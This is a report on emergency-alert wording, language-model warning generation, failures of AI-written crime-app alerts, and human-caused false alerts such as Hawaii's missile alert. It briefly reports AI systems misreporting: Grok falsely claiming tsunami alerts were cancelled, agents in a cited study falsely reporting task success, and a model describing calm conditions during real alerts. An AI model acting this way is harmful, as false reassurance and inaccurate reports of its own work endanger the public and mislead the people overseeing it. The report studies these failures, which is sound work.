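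Removing the source, location or time from the message had no clear effect on these measures, but this doesn't show that real alerts can omit them. Participants knew they were reading a test message, so they had little reason to question whether the sender was genuine, and they didn't have to work out whether a real danger would reach them.

Olson, Walpole and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Hazard Naming in Wireless Emergency Alerts*, confirmed part of this with 579 residents of Sacramento, California. Naming the hazard and its signs improved understanding for a civil disturbance, a dam failure and a wildfire. For the wildfire, where people thought the recommended actions were difficult, it also made them more confident that they could act.

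*Content Mapping* (Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, August 2026) reports a fuller version of the removal test. It compared a complete message with versions that each lacked one of the five elements, for a wildfire and for a chemical release. The harm from an omission depended on both the element and the hazard, so neither a writer short of space nor software that shortens messages can rely on a single ranking of the elements for every emergency.

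### What survey answers can show about behavior

Because the researchers assigned messages at random, they can reasonably attribute differences in understanding to the wording. If people sitting calmly at a computer can't work out from a message what they should do, they are unlikely to do better when an alert arrives at three in the morning.

People's stated intentions are much weaker evidence of how they would respond to an alert. *The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2023) gives three reasons. An imagined scenario leaves out what people would see, hear and learn from those around them. People overestimate their willingness to act when nothing is at stake. A survey can't reproduce the obstacles of a real emergency, such as having no car or having to collect a child first. These problems affect everyone in an experiment, so one message can still outscore another, but an authority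 can't use the difference in scores to predict how many more people would leave or how much sooner.

In the Boulder survey, which asked about a real flood, about a third of people were already checking local media before the first phone alert, and almost half were doing so within 15 minutes after it. People who received an alert with a web link reported waiting an average of 112 minutes before they began avoiding flooded areas, compared with 298 minutes for people who didn't. Those who followed the link spent an average of 48 minutes on the linked material, so looking for information and acting promptly don't always conflict.

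Times varied widely around those averages, with a standard deviation of more than ten hours in each group. People were also recalling their own behavior, and those who noticed and remembered a link may have been more attentive to begin with. The survey suggests that a link does no harm, but it can't establish that a link makes people act three hours sooner.

### What officials have sent

An AI system would have to write better warnings than officials do, and officials' warnings are usually incomplete. In *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023) checked 6,080 alerts from 2012 to 2022 for the five elements and found that only 8.5 percent had them all. The share was 2.9 percent for 90-character alerts and 21.1 percent for 360-character ones.

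Olson, in *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, a presentation of the same count for FEMA, shows how often each element appeared.

| Element | 90-character alerts | 360-character alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 81% | 92% |
| Name of the hazard | 70% | 81% |
| Guidance | 64% | 88% |
| Time | 33% | 54% |
| Source | 27% | 52% |
| **All five** | **3%** | **21%** |

The count excludes NWS alerts, missing-person alerts, tests, cancellations and messages in Spanish, so it mostly describes other authorities' warnings about local emergencies. In *Ember Alerts*, Kuligowski, Waugh and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in 1,284 wildfire alerts, which named the place, hazard and action more often than the sender or time.

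Longer alerts were seven times as likely as shorter ones to be complete, but almost four in five still lacked at least one of the five elements. The usual omissions were the time and the sender's name, although an authority can always supply its own name. Alerting software could block longer messages that lack either element without using AI. With that rule, about 65 percent of the longer messages would have been complete, assuming that the other three elements appeared independently of one another.

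Any program that fills in all five fields can beat the officials' 8.5 percent completeness rate. But in the ten-year count, the researchers checked whether an alert gave a location or an instruction, not whether that information was correct. A language model that invented an evacuation route would score as well as an official who gave the correct one. AI-written alerts should therefore have to be at least as accurate as officials' alerts, as well as more complete.

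### One alert, rewritten

Here is an invented alert of 82 characters, much like many that authorities send:

> Flash flood in your area. Proceed to higher ground. Check local media for updates.

The alert names no sender and gives no time, and "your area" could mean the creek bank or the whole county. Boulder residents disagreed widely about what "proceed to higher ground" meant. The last sentence, more than a third of the text, tells people to look for information.

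A complete version takes 306 characters:

> Alder County Emergency Management: FLASH FLOOD on Miller Creek will reach homes between Mill Road and the railroad by 3:40 AM. Fast, deep water can sweep away people and cars. LEAVE NOW ON FOOT. Walk uphill to Alder High School on Oak Street. DO NOT drive or cross the creek. Listen to 98.1 FM for updates.

| Element | Short alert | Complete alert |
|---|---|---|
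| Source | None | Alder County Emergency Management |
| Hazard | Flash flood | Flash flood on Miller Creek, with fast, deep water that can sweep away people and cars |
| Location | "In your area" | Homes between Mill Road and the railroad |
| Time | None | Water by 3:40 AM; leave now |
| Guidance | "Proceed to higher ground" | Walk uphill to the high school; do not drive or cross the creek |

The complete alert also contains more claims that could be wrong. A person or system must know when the water will arrive, which homes it will reach, whether the path to the school is dry and whether the school is open. In PreventionWeb's wildfire example, the vague original says only that a fire is approaching and people should evacuate. The improved version tells them to go south on one highway and warns that fire has blocked another road. That advice could save lives, but only if the sender's information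 about the roads is current.

If a system doesn't have a fact, it should leave that fact out or mark it as unknown. An official can phone the fire chief to ask about a road, but an automatic system has only the data its designers connected to it. To issue a complete warning, it needs live information on roads and shelters as well as a good detector.

### Writing from templates

Most of a good warning can be written before the emergency. Sutton, Olson and Waugh built the Warning Lexicon, a free collection of phrases for phone alerts, starting with 470 message templates from eight US metropolitan areas. They broke the templates into parts, then asked specialists in each hazard to check the facts and communication experts to check the language. The lexicon covers 48 hazards and their effects, and includes 112 statements about how people can protect themselves.

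An official chooses the hazard, picks from the matching statements, and fills in the place, the time and the name of the agency. FEMA's drafting dashboard uses this material. In a talk published by Whole Community News (2024), Sutton explained that the software takes the writer through each of the five elements in turn and lets officials prepare templates before an emergency. Few seem to have prepared templates without help. FEMA has trained more than 1,200 people in writing warnings since 2020, and only about 10 percent of them reported having 90-character messages ready beforehand.

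Software could fill in the same fields. A detector would supply the type of hazard, a map the street names and a forecast the time. Officials could read every fixed sentence months ahead and test how the fields fit together. The system could still choose the wrong template or insert the wrong street. It would also do badly in events that the template's writers did not foresee, such as a flood that cuts off the usual shelter. That is a good reason to call in a person for unusual cases and use the template for common ones.

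Templates also make translation safer because fluent speakers can translate and check the fixed sentences in advance, leaving only details such as the place and time to insert. As part of its work on multilingual alerting, the FCC has created standard templates for the most common and most urgent phone alerts. The Warning Lexicon was still available only in English in August 2025.

The ShakeAlert message is a template with no fields: "Earthquake! Expect shaking. Drop, Cover, Hold On. Protect yourself now. -USGS ShakeAlert." It gives no location, but people with only seconds to act don't need one to take cover. At about four words a second, they can read the message in three seconds. The complete flood alert above would take about 14 seconds, which is longer than the warning some people get before an earthquake. The USGS wants phones to speak earthquake alerts aloud so that people don't have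 to read them.

### Retiring the 90-character alert

In June 2026 the FCC proposed to end the requirement that carriers support 90-character alerts on older equipment. Because of that requirement, authorities must in practice write a short message for every alert, while the 360-character version is optional. This may help explain why 69 percent of the alerts in the ten-year count were short, although the longer format only became available in 2019.

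The FCC expects that writing one message instead of two would save time in an emergency. Local officials told the agency that the 90-character format also produces bad warnings. Santa Barbara County called 90 characters "insufficient for modern public alerting," and King County, Washington, said it was very hard to fit all five elements into an understandable message of that length.

Dropping the short version, though, might leave the people who now depend on it with no alert at all. In a national test in 2023, 2.2 percent of phones could display only 90 characters, and the testers could not classify another 17 percent. Some carriers still run older networks, mainly in US territories. The FCC has asked how many such phones and networks remain, and whether broadcasts, road signs or local notification systems could reach their users instead.

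Software weakens the argument about time, because a program given the five facts can produce both versions at once. Authorities could make the longer alert standard and keep the short one for old phones. The short alert can be specific too. "Alder County: FLASH FLOOD at Mill Road by 3:40 AM. WALK UPHILL to high school NOW." has 82 characters, the same as the poor alert above. It leaves out the edge of the danger area and the warning not to drive, but it includes who is sending the warning, what is coming, where, when and what to do.

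## Warnings written by language models and the errors they make

Agencies and software companies are interested in language models because the models could write a warning about any emergency, including those that template writers didn't foresee, at any length and in dozens of languages. But a model can also write false statements in the same official style as true ones, and people who have only the message can't tell the difference.

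### From a bulletin to a warning

*Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, gives an example of a bad alert for an imaginary county where a derailed train is leaking ammonia. The alert calls the danger area an "ERZ," places it in "sectors 7A & 7B" and tells everyone there to "initiate SIP protocols." SIP stands for shelter in place, which most residents wouldn't know. The alert also tells people not to evacuate.

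Language models are good at putting this sort of text into plain English. From the same facts, one might write:

> County Emergency Management: A derailed train is leaking AMMONIA, a poisonous gas, north of Highway 54 and west of I-49. If you are in this area, GO INDOORS NOW. Close doors and windows and turn off fans and air conditioning. DO NOT DRIVE AWAY. Stay inside until we tell you it is safe.

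This version has 286 characters, so it fits in a phone alert. To produce it without a person, software would assemble a record of the emergency from sensors, a forecast or an official bulletin, then pass some of that record to the model with instructions. In a 2024 trial described in *Harnessing AI with emergency alerts and warnings*, the consulting firm Guidehouse told a model to include the five elements of a complete message and gave it sample phone alerts of 90 and 360 characters. The firm also told the model to check whether the user had left anything out. In a fully automatic system, other software would then translate the model's text, check its length and submit it to IPAWS.

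Errors can enter at each of these steps. Suppose the wind turns 15 minutes after the county's bulletin and the gas drifts south. If the software still supplies the old bulletin, the model will write a clear warning for the wrong neighborhoods.

The model may also add information. The advice about fans and air conditioning doesn't appear in the county's alert. It is standard for a gas leak, so it improves the warning here, but a model could just as easily direct people to a shelter that isn't open.

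Details can also disappear. The county's alert says the area is "generally" north of the highway and names two sectors. The plain version leaves out the word "generally" and the sector names. If sector 7B extends a little south of the road, families there will think the warning isn't for them.

Times are easy to get wrong because computers often record them in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). A flood forecast for 08:40 UTC would reach Texas at 3:40 a.m. local time in summer. If a model wrote "8:40 AM" in the warning, people would expect the flood five hours later than forecast.

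The most dangerous error is telling people to take the wrong protective action. During a chemical leak, people may need to leave or stay inside, depending on the chemical and how it spreads, and a warning that confuses the two could send them out into the gas. A translation that dropped the "not" from "do not go outside" could have the same effect.

A more capable model would probably make fewer mistakes in wording and translation, but it couldn't correct for the change in the wind, because nothing in its input would show that the wind had changed.

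### Replaying real weather alerts

Fadurudeen replayed NWS alerts to test what a model does when its most important input is missing. The work began during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, when Fadurudeen compared the full version of a weather assistant with a basic version that received only the season and current conditions. The basic version's output stated that there were no active alerts, when the NWS had issued two.

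To find out how common this was, Fadurudeen recorded alerts for 61 American cities over four days in October 2026 and turned them into repeatable test cases. The 117 cases consisted of 69 with an alert in force, 32 with no alert, and 16 in foreign cities that the NWS doesn't cover. Each case went through five setups, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| What the model received | Dealt correctly with a real alert | Described calm or no threat during an alert | Reported any danger in a quiet case | Reported moderate or worse danger in a quiet case |
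|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and the assistant's regular prompt | 58 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts and a neutral prompt | 65 of 69 | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Neutral prompt, no alerts | 17 of 69 | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| The same, plus an instruction to say that it couldn't see alerts | 9 of 69 | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Only a question about how to prepare | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 | Not rated | Not rated |

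The last row has a zero for describing calm only because the model never gave any guidance. Each time, it responded with a question about what the person was preparing for.

The false alarms under the neutral prompt look less serious given that the model rated the danger "minor" in 27 of 28 ratings. A system that sent warnings only for ratings of moderate or higher would have raised one false alarm in 32 quiet cases.

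Without the alert data, the same rule would have raised 15. The model also described calm conditions in more than a third of cases with a real alert, so losing one data feed increased both false alarms and false reassurance. A warning system that loses its feed should therefore stop writing messages and page someone. Fadurudeen recommends that software at least distinguish between finding no alert and failing to check for one.

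Asking the model to disclose that it couldn't see alerts was a poor substitute, as it did so in only 12 of 69 answers. An earlier trial with 16 cases had found no false reassurance under this instruction, which made the instruction look like a complete fix. An agency that tested a prompt on a dozen past storms could be misled in the same way.

With the regular prompt and the alert data, eight of the 66 answers (about 12%) were flawed. Three played down the alert, four addressed a different hazard and one gave no useful answer.

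In another three alert cases, the assistant returned nothing. The software limited each answer to 500 tokens, the word fragments in which a model produces text. When Fadurudeen ran the failed cases again, they succeeded but used 439 to 488 tokens, so the limit probably caused the failures. Complicated emergencies need longer answers, so they are the most likely to hit such a limit. In an automatic warning system, an empty answer caused by this limit would be a missed event.

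The effects of changing the prompt were hard to predict. Adding the regular prompt's sentence about not inventing urgency to the neutral prompt reduced the number of quiet cases given a danger rating from 28 to 10. But removing that sentence from the regular prompt raised the number only from zero to one, so something else in the regular prompt, which the experiment did not identify, also kept the ratings down. An agency should rerun all its test cases after changing even one line of its prompt.

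The confusion of test bulletins with real alerts is simpler to fix. The NWS labels its tests, but the assistant's software ignored the label. Fadurudeen discovered this only because one of the model's answers described the alert as a test. A fixed rule that discards everything not marked "Actual" would be far more dependable than relying on the model to identify tests.

### How much weight the replay can bear

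Fadurudeen, who built the assistant, labeled its answers, and no second rater checked the labels. The first round of labeling found false reassurance in six of the 66 answers from the regular setup. Fadurudeen reread the six, decided that none of them denied the danger, and wrote more detailed categories that reduced the count to zero. The new categories applied to every setup and added some cases and removed others, but Fadurudeen wrote them after the first result was known. Fadurudeen had also entered the assistant in an Amazon competition with prize money, and the results were still pending.

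Even if the labels are right, zero in 66 is consistent with a true rate as high as 5.5 percent. The 69 alert cases came from only 59 separate events, and hardly any involved tornadoes, hurricanes, extreme heat or fire weather, because the alerts were issued in late October. The assistant's software gave the model only the headline and a few other details of each alert, not the full text or the official instructions. Nobody scored whether the advice was correct.

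The finding that the model needs the alert data is still convincing, because the difference is so large and has an obvious explanation. The exact rates apply to one model and one assistant, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's newest model when it was tested.

### Wrong advice in otherwise good messages

In *CrisiText*, Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2025) had language models write emergency warnings. They started with descriptions of real emergencies from FEMA's archive of past alerts and a database of terrorist attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, turned each description into a list of events and then wrote a message of up to 300 characters about each event. Its instructions included expert advice on tone and FEMA's guidance for that type of emergency. This produced more than 100,000 messages covering 13 types of emergency, along with three deliberately flawed versions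 of each message.

Two experts in crisis communication read 1,000 of the messages that were meant to be good. They flagged five for wrong advice and made small corrections to another 38, such as changing "loud explosion" to "explosion."

At a rate of one bad message in 200, about 30 of the 6,080 official phone alerts in the ten-year count described earlier would have given wrong advice. The actual number that did is unknown, because the count didn't cover whether the instructions were right. The one-in-200 rate comes from a sample of 1,000, which is small for measuring such a rare error, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 percent.

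GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024 and is far weaker than the models available at the end of 2026, so this error rate is mostly of historical interest. But the experts' review was an easier test than a real emergency, because they judged each message against an event that the model itself had extracted. They could have missed information that the model lost or added during extraction.

In one example from the collection, an NWS bulletin warned of landslides in western Washington, especially around the bluffs at Mukilteo. The model split the bulletin into several events, the first of which was that heavy rain had saturated the ground. The message for that event addresses all of western Washington and tells people to move indoors during heavy rain, but it doesn't mention landslides. Nothing in the message is obviously false, but a person living below the bluffs wouldn't learn from it what the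 danger was.

Language models can also add information. A simplified version of the instructions for extracting events from weather bulletins includes the phrase "indicate danger when unspecified," which could lead a model to describe a threat that the forecaster never mentioned. Fadurudeen's prompt includes nearly the opposite instruction, not to invent urgency.

Gonella and colleagues also tested a model on unfamiliar hazards. They trained Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, on two of three emergency types (attacks, tornadoes and winter weather) and had it write warnings about the third. One version had FEMA's guidance and the other did not. A larger model compared the results and rated the advice written with the guidance better 74 percent of the time for attacks, 71 percent for winter weather and 63 percent for tornadoes.

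The guidance improved only the advice, and made almost no difference to how closely the description of the threat matched the reference message. A model can learn how to announce a danger from other emergencies, but it needs a source for the protective action it recommends. Fluent writing is therefore weak evidence that the advice is sound in a new type of emergency.

The researchers say that such tools should assist experts, not replace them. They acknowledge that they did little analysis of factual accuracy, which is the main thing an agency would need to know about before letting a model send warnings on its own.

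### Warnings in several languages

A model that writes in many languages could reach people who now get no warning they can read. *CrisiLangs* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) extended the earlier collection to Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian. Native speakers translated the 1,000 messages the experts had reviewed, and the researchers trained a single Llama 3.1 model on these four languages and English.

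A language model wrote warnings with and without FEMA's guidance in its prompt. For each version, a native speaker with expertise in crisis communication chose the best of three possible messages for each of 50 events. The English, Italian, German and Greek reviewers found an acceptable message almost every time. The Bulgarian reviewer rejected all three messages for 13 of the 50 events when the model had the guidance, because of errors in the text. Without the guidance, the same reviewer always chose one, though some of the messages still had flaws.

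Four of the five reviewers preferred the version without guidance, which complicates the earlier finding that guidance improves the advice. Gonella and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned much of the guidance from the training messages, and that the long instructions led it to give less weight to the details of the event. That may be true for familiar hazards, the only kind tested. For an unfamiliar hazard, leaving out the guidance would remove the model's best source of correct advice.

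Only one person judged each language, and this small 2024 model is a poor guide to how well current models write Bulgarian. The wider concern about translation has more support. Gonella and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ticona and Anastasopoulos, which tested translation systems and language models on crisis texts in 30 languages. Quality dropped substantially, especially for languages with little training data and for translation out of English, the kinds of translation an American county would most need.

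An accurate translation can still be a bad warning. The researchers had to replace the US emergency number, 911, with the European 112, because an accurate Italian translation of "call 911" would give people in Rome the wrong number. A translation can also be too long. The English messages averaged 269 characters and the Greek ones 331. At that ratio, a 300-character English alert would take about 370 characters in Greek, which is too long for a phone alert in the American system. A model that shortened the text automatically might cut the location or the instruction.

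Issuing a warning in more languages also creates more chances for error. If each version independently had a one-in-200 chance of giving wrong advice, about one in 40 warnings issued in five languages would give wrong advice in at least one of them. The official on duty might be able to read only one of the five languages.

### What agencies use

Most AI products on sale to emergency managers do not send warnings on their own. Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) identified 1,179 products from 717 companies in *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a survey by the research organization RAND. They found that AI helps detect threats and draft and translate public alerts, while fixed rules or people still control delivery. Drafting with generative AI is the newest of these uses.

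The survey relied almost entirely on public information, much of it from the companies themselves, and used language models to gather it. The survey can't show which products agencies use or how well they work. The questions that Jensen and colleagues say still need research include whether language models can effectively support emergency management at all.

They did find two practical weaknesses that matter for automatic warnings. Most of the products stop working when the internet connection fails, as it often does in storms and fires, and 68 percent of the companies don't advertise round-the-clock technical help. A county that automated its warnings because nobody might answer the phone at 3:00 a.m. could be unable to get technical help if the system failed at that hour.

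Florida's BEACON service shows how AI can help deliver warnings without deciding to issue them. According to Jensen and colleagues, BEACON automatically captures government alerts and rebroadcasts them on radio, television and streaming channels, using a synthetic voice in multiple languages. Because it only relays alerts that a government agency has already issued, it can't warn of a flood that no agency has reported. It could still mispronounce a street name or mistranslate an instruction. Unless someone checks each translation, listeners who rely on it hear wording that no official has approved.

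Staff also use general chatbots informally, as with the false wind graphic during Hurricane Isaias. The account of that incident is specific but secondhand. Bittle heard it from Laura Myers, who directs a public safety center at the University of Alabama and had learned of it from a meteorologist. Myers said the county emergency manager wanted local partners to focus on the risk and had asked AI to help. "It did what he wanted it to do," she said. The manager already believed the danger was serious, and the chatbot supplied a convincing picture of it.

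Forecasters have made similar mistakes. In January 2026 the NWS deleted a forecast map of Idaho that showed towns that don't exist, including "Whata Bod" (Idaho Business Review's *‘Whata Bod’* (2026)). A spokeswoman said a local office had used AI to create the background map and quickly corrected it. The agency told reporters it doesn't commonly use AI for public material but doesn't prohibit it. The mistake was in the map and not necessarily in the forecast, but in an emergency people need the town names to work out whether they are in danger.

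A person published both graphics, so neither is an example of AI acting without approval.

### Text that nobody checked

Chatbots and commercial apps already send emergency information to the public without anyone reading it first. Their messages aren't official warnings, but they offer some evidence of what unreviewed text looks like.

On July 29, 2025, authorities issued tsunami alerts around the Pacific. In *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, Beaty (2025) describes how AI-generated videos of giant waves spread within minutes, many drawing millions of views. Grok, the chatbot built into the social media site X, falsely told users that the alerts had been canceled. Requiring officials to approve official warnings would not prevent such false claims, because Grok is not part of the warning system.

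The Grok error is also a reason to be stricter about messages that end a warning than about those that begin one. A false cancellation can bring people back down to the beach before a tsunami arrives, which is more dangerous than sending them uphill unnecessarily. An authority that let software issue tsunami warnings automatically could still require a person to approve the all-clear, since waiting a few more minutes on high ground does little harm.

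404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review*, based on three sources, reports that the crime-alert app Citizen used AI to write alerts from emergency radio traffic and sent them to users before any employee had seen them. In one alert, the AI wrote "murder vehicle accident" instead of "motor vehicle accident." Others included people's names and license plates. One source said the priority was speed, and staff corrected mistakes after the alerts went out.

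CrimeRadar, which also uses AI to summarize police and fire radio, made several of the errors described above. In December 2025 it reported that someone had shot a teenager in downtown Columbia, Missouri. According to KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* (2025), the police chief said the app had based its report on radio traffic from three other counties. The app also cited a "Genevieve County," which doesn't exist in Missouri, although Ste. Genevieve County does.

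In Bend, Oregon, CrimeRadar issued an alert suggesting that someone had shot a police officer. Officers were taking children toy shopping for a charity event called "Shop with a Cop," which the app seems to have transcribed as "shot with a cop." Futurism's *Radio Slop* quotes a local official who called this frightening for police families. In Longmont, Colorado, CrimeRadar reported an apartment fire that the city knew nothing about. Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* notes that the linked recording didn't mention a location.

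CrimeRadar's spokesperson told the Athol Daily News that someone will update or remove a report if a public safety agency points out a discrepancy, and that the company reviews its audio processing after removing a post. That leaves police and fire departments to check alerts after the public has read them. KBIA found that false reports often spread on social media before police could correct them.

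A list of mistakes can't provide an error rate, since accurate alerts don't make the news. The apps also have a harder task than an official system would, because they interpret clipped speech over noisy radio. A model that received the hazard and location as data fields wouldn't have to interpret speech, so it wouldn't mistake "shop" for "shot."

Monitoring emergency radio might still help detect threats early. In the Eaton Fire, the commander who first saw the need to evacuate more of west Altadena learned of it by overhearing radio reports. Software that listened to every channel might have picked up such reports sooner. The app errors are a good reason to have such software alert the command post, where someone can check with the crew, instead of warning the public directly.

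### Checking the text without a person

If nobody reads a warning before it goes out, software has to look for the errors. It can easily catch some by comparing every place name in the message with a map of the area, which would have stopped both "Genevieve County" and "Whata Bod," or by comparing the hazard, times and street names with the original data and rejecting a message that doesn't match. But the map check would have flagged the false Columbia shooting only because the alert happened to name a county that doesn't exist. If every place in it had been real, the program would have had to check where the radio messages came from to catch the error.

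Errors of meaning are much harder to detect. Fadurudeen wrote a program that searched the answers for phrases that suggested false reassurance. It flagged 21 answers, but only four of them were among the 57 cases identified by hand labeling. By the program's count, the instruction to admit missing alerts cut false reassurance from 22 to 6 percent of answers. The hand labels showed no improvement, so an agency that relied on such a program would have adopted an ineffective instruction.

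The standard scores for generated text don't solve this. They measure how closely a message resembles a reference written by a person. The Bulgarian messages scored about the same with the guidance as without it, although the reviewer rejected far more of them. Gonella and colleagues also found that one popular scoring program ignores letters outside the Latin alphabet by default, which would have discarded about 98 percent of the Bulgarian text before scoring. A live system couldn't calculate these scores because no reference message exists during a new emergency.

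A second language model could review the first one's warnings. Gonella and colleagues trained one to repair flawed warnings, and a third model chose its versions as having better advice about 85 percent of the time. In a separate comparison, the third model's choices had matched those of human judges in 83 percent of cases, so they are useful but far from conclusive evidence. A reviewing model could detect an instruction that makes no sense for the hazard, but it couldn't detect that a shelter had closed unless it had data that the writing model lacked.

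A more promising approach is to make the writing model show where each fact came from. Fadurudeen cites *Failure-Transparent Agents*, a September 2026 test in which AI agents carried out 100 tasks with deliberately broken tools. The agents falsely reported success 22.8 percent of the time. Telling them to be open about failures cut this to 9.3 percent, and requiring them to report their evidence in a fixed structure cut it to 0.8 percent. However, the tasks weren't public warnings, and a visible tool failure is easier to report than an alert that never arrives.

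A warning system could apply the same idea by having the model link each place, time and instruction to an entry in the original data or in a list of vetted advice. Software would then hold back any message with an unsupported claim. For the ammonia leak, it would allow the advice about fans and air conditioning if that advice was on the vetted list, but it would hold back a message that named an invented shelter.

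This check brings the model's output much closer to a template. The model could still select the relevant facts and state them clearly, but it could no longer write freely. The check would also work less well in emergencies that nobody foresaw, where a language model has the greatest advantage over a template. The list might contain no advice that fits, and the software would then have to hold the warning until a person decided what advice to give.

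## What human approval catches and what it misses

Holding a doubtful warning for human review helps only if the reviewer is likely to notice what is wrong with it. Six well-documented false alerts in the United States, Canada and Chile went out even though people had control of them. In three of these cases, the employee who prepared the alert also released it, so a human signed off but no second person checked it.

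### Hawaii's missile alert

On the morning of January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed an official alert about an incoming ballistic missile, although nobody had fired one. The alert told people to take shelter immediately and ended with "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) describes what FCC investigators learned about the alert.

At 8:05 a.m. a night-shift supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency began a drill for the incoming day shift. The supervisor phoned the three officers on duty, pretended to be US Pacific Command and played a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise," but the middle came from the script for a real attack and included the words "this is not a drill." The day-shift supervisor had thought the drill was for the night shift, so wasn't there to oversee it.

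The other officers who heard the call recognized it as a drill. The officer at the alerting terminal reported hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise," and chose the live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. At 8:07 the officer clicked yes on a prompt that read "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The software used the same prompt for tests and did not show the text of the message again.

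The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so investigators could not rule out that the officer knew about the drill and picked the wrong item by accident. The confirmation prompt would not catch either mistake, because someone who believes a missile is coming will confirm the alert, and so will someone who thinks they are sending a test.

McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told senators that requiring a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert. This is convincing because the sender's colleagues in the room had understood the call correctly. If the recording had left out the word "exercise", a second officer might have made the same mistake. Hawaii has since required two officers to validate every alert and test.

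Software could also have stopped the alert by checking the military's tracking data for a launch, since Pacific Command already knew there was no missile. But Hawaii would have only about 12 to 15 minutes to respond to a real missile from North Korea, so a check that blocked the alert whenever the data link failed could be disastrous. Software could instead hold live alerts during a registered drill until a supervisor confirmed them. That would work only if somebody registered the drill, and Hawaii's two supervisors had failed to agree even on who was taking part.

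The agency had also run six missile drills in the previous eight days. According to Civil Beat (2018), the FCC concluded that so much testing without proper safeguards made a false alert more likely.

### Thirty-eight minutes to correct it

At 8:08 the officer's own phone sounded, and the staff learned that they had alerted the public. By 8:10 the agency's director had told Pacific Command that there was no launch. At 8:12 staff canceled the alert. A cancellation stops further transmission, but it doesn't remove the message from phones or send an all-clear.

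The agency posted a correction on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20. The governor shared it four minutes later and afterwards explained that he hadn't known his Twitter password. At 8:27 staff met to discuss sending a correction through the alert systems, and at 8:30 they called FEMA to ask which type of message to use. According to the Star-Advertiser, a federal inspector general later found that the agency could have sent the correction without FEMA's approval. It went out through the alert systems at 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alert.

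Officials knew the alert was false for nearly all of that delay. They had no procedure for a false alert and no correction ready to send. After they decided what kind of message to send, writing and releasing it took 14 minutes.

In a later survey, 28 percent of respondents said they initially believed the alert, 45 percent were unsure and 27 percent did not believe it. More than a quarter did not check any other source. Some residents discounted the threat because they heard no sirens, but sirens sounded in a few places, which seemed to confirm the alert. Checking other sources can help people recognize a false alarm, but in Hawaii people who checked got contradictory answers.

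### Tests that became alerts

Ontario's false alert also began at a shift change. At 7:23 a.m. on January 12, 2020, people across the province received an emergency alert about an incident at the Pickering nuclear power station, near Toronto, although no incident had occurred.

The duty officer at the province's emergency operations center was supposed to log in to the live alerting system, log out, and send a practice alert in the training system. The officer believed they had switched systems but was still in the live one. According to the Government of Ontario's investigation, the two systems looked alike, could be open at the same time and held identical nuclear templates. The training versions were not labeled as exercises.

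Staff generally understood who had to approve an alert, but the written policy didn't mention approval and the software didn't require it. One user could draft and send an alert. A second person would very probably have asked why the center was announcing a nuclear emergency. A simple program could also have checked the alert, because Ontario's nuclear plan sets out notifications that should take place in a real emergency. The live system could have required a reference number from the plant's notification before releasing the message.

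The officer recognized the mistake immediately, but the correction took 108 minutes. Supervisors weren't sure whether to send it as an intrusive alert, which interrupts broadcasts and sounds phones, and most of them had no training on the system. Pelmorex, the company that runs the system, advised against a second alert. Meanwhile, an email about an unrelated power outage at the plant confused senior officials.

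Requiring senior approval for a correction kept a false nuclear warning uncorrected for longer. The plant's operator publicly called the warning an error at 8:06, and communications staff had drafted a correction by 8:10. A deputy minister's office approved the wording about half an hour later, at 8:43, but the correction did not go out until 9:11.

Connecticut had made a similar mistake 15 years earlier. On February 1, 2005, a state employee entered the wrong code during a planned test of the broadcast alert system, and radio and television stations announced the evacuation of the entire state. A program that accepted only the test code during a scheduled test would have blocked the false alert.

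About 11 percent of residents received the evacuation order while it was on the air, and 63 percent of those were a little concerned or not concerned at all. The most common response was to change the channel to look for confirmation, and only 1 percent tried to leave the state. People who ignored the order often explained that it named no threat and no area smaller than Connecticut, so in this case the missing details limited the harm.

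### A bulletin for another coast

At 7:08 p.m. on November 29, 2026, an earthquake of about magnitude 7.4 struck near Alaska's Aleutian Islands. Six minutes later, the National Tsunami Warning Center issued a bulletin. Its warning area did not include Washington State, although forecasters were still assessing the danger to other parts of the Pacific coast. Washington's warning center then sounded all 121 of its coastal tsunami sirens, possibly because two people made the same mistake.

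OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026) quotes state spokesperson Karina Shagren as saying staff had "activated the sirens before fully understanding the warning." Residents reported gridlock and minor collisions as people drove to high ground. KIRO 7's *False tsunami alarm causes panic for WA coastal communities* (2026) describes long traffic backups in Ocean Shores, a town on a low peninsula. The county's 911 center took more than 900 calls in 90 minutes.

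Washington already expects at least two staff members to read each bulletin together and then decide, according to Shagren in The Sequim Post's *False Tsunami Alarm Exposes Gap in Washington's Emergency Warning Procedures* (2026). The state is still reviewing whether staff did so in this incident. If they didn't, the incident shows that staff can skip a second check when the software doesn't enforce it. If they did, two people misread the same page, which would weaken the argument for relying on a second approver.

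Software could have prevented this false alarm by comparing the bulletin's warning area with the sirens' locations. A siren system that started automatically whenever a federal tsunami warning covered Washington would have stayed silent. This is the clearest of the six cases in which a machine would have done better than the people, and it would not have needed AI.

Staff also had more time than they used. According to a state analysis, waves from a far larger earthquake near Kodiak Island, which is closer than the Aleutians, would take more than three hours to reach towns such as Westport. Reading the bulletin for ten minutes would have used less than 6 percent of that time. State procedure puts speed first for any tsunami warning, which makes sense for an earthquake just offshore but encourages unnecessary haste when the earthquake is in Alaska.

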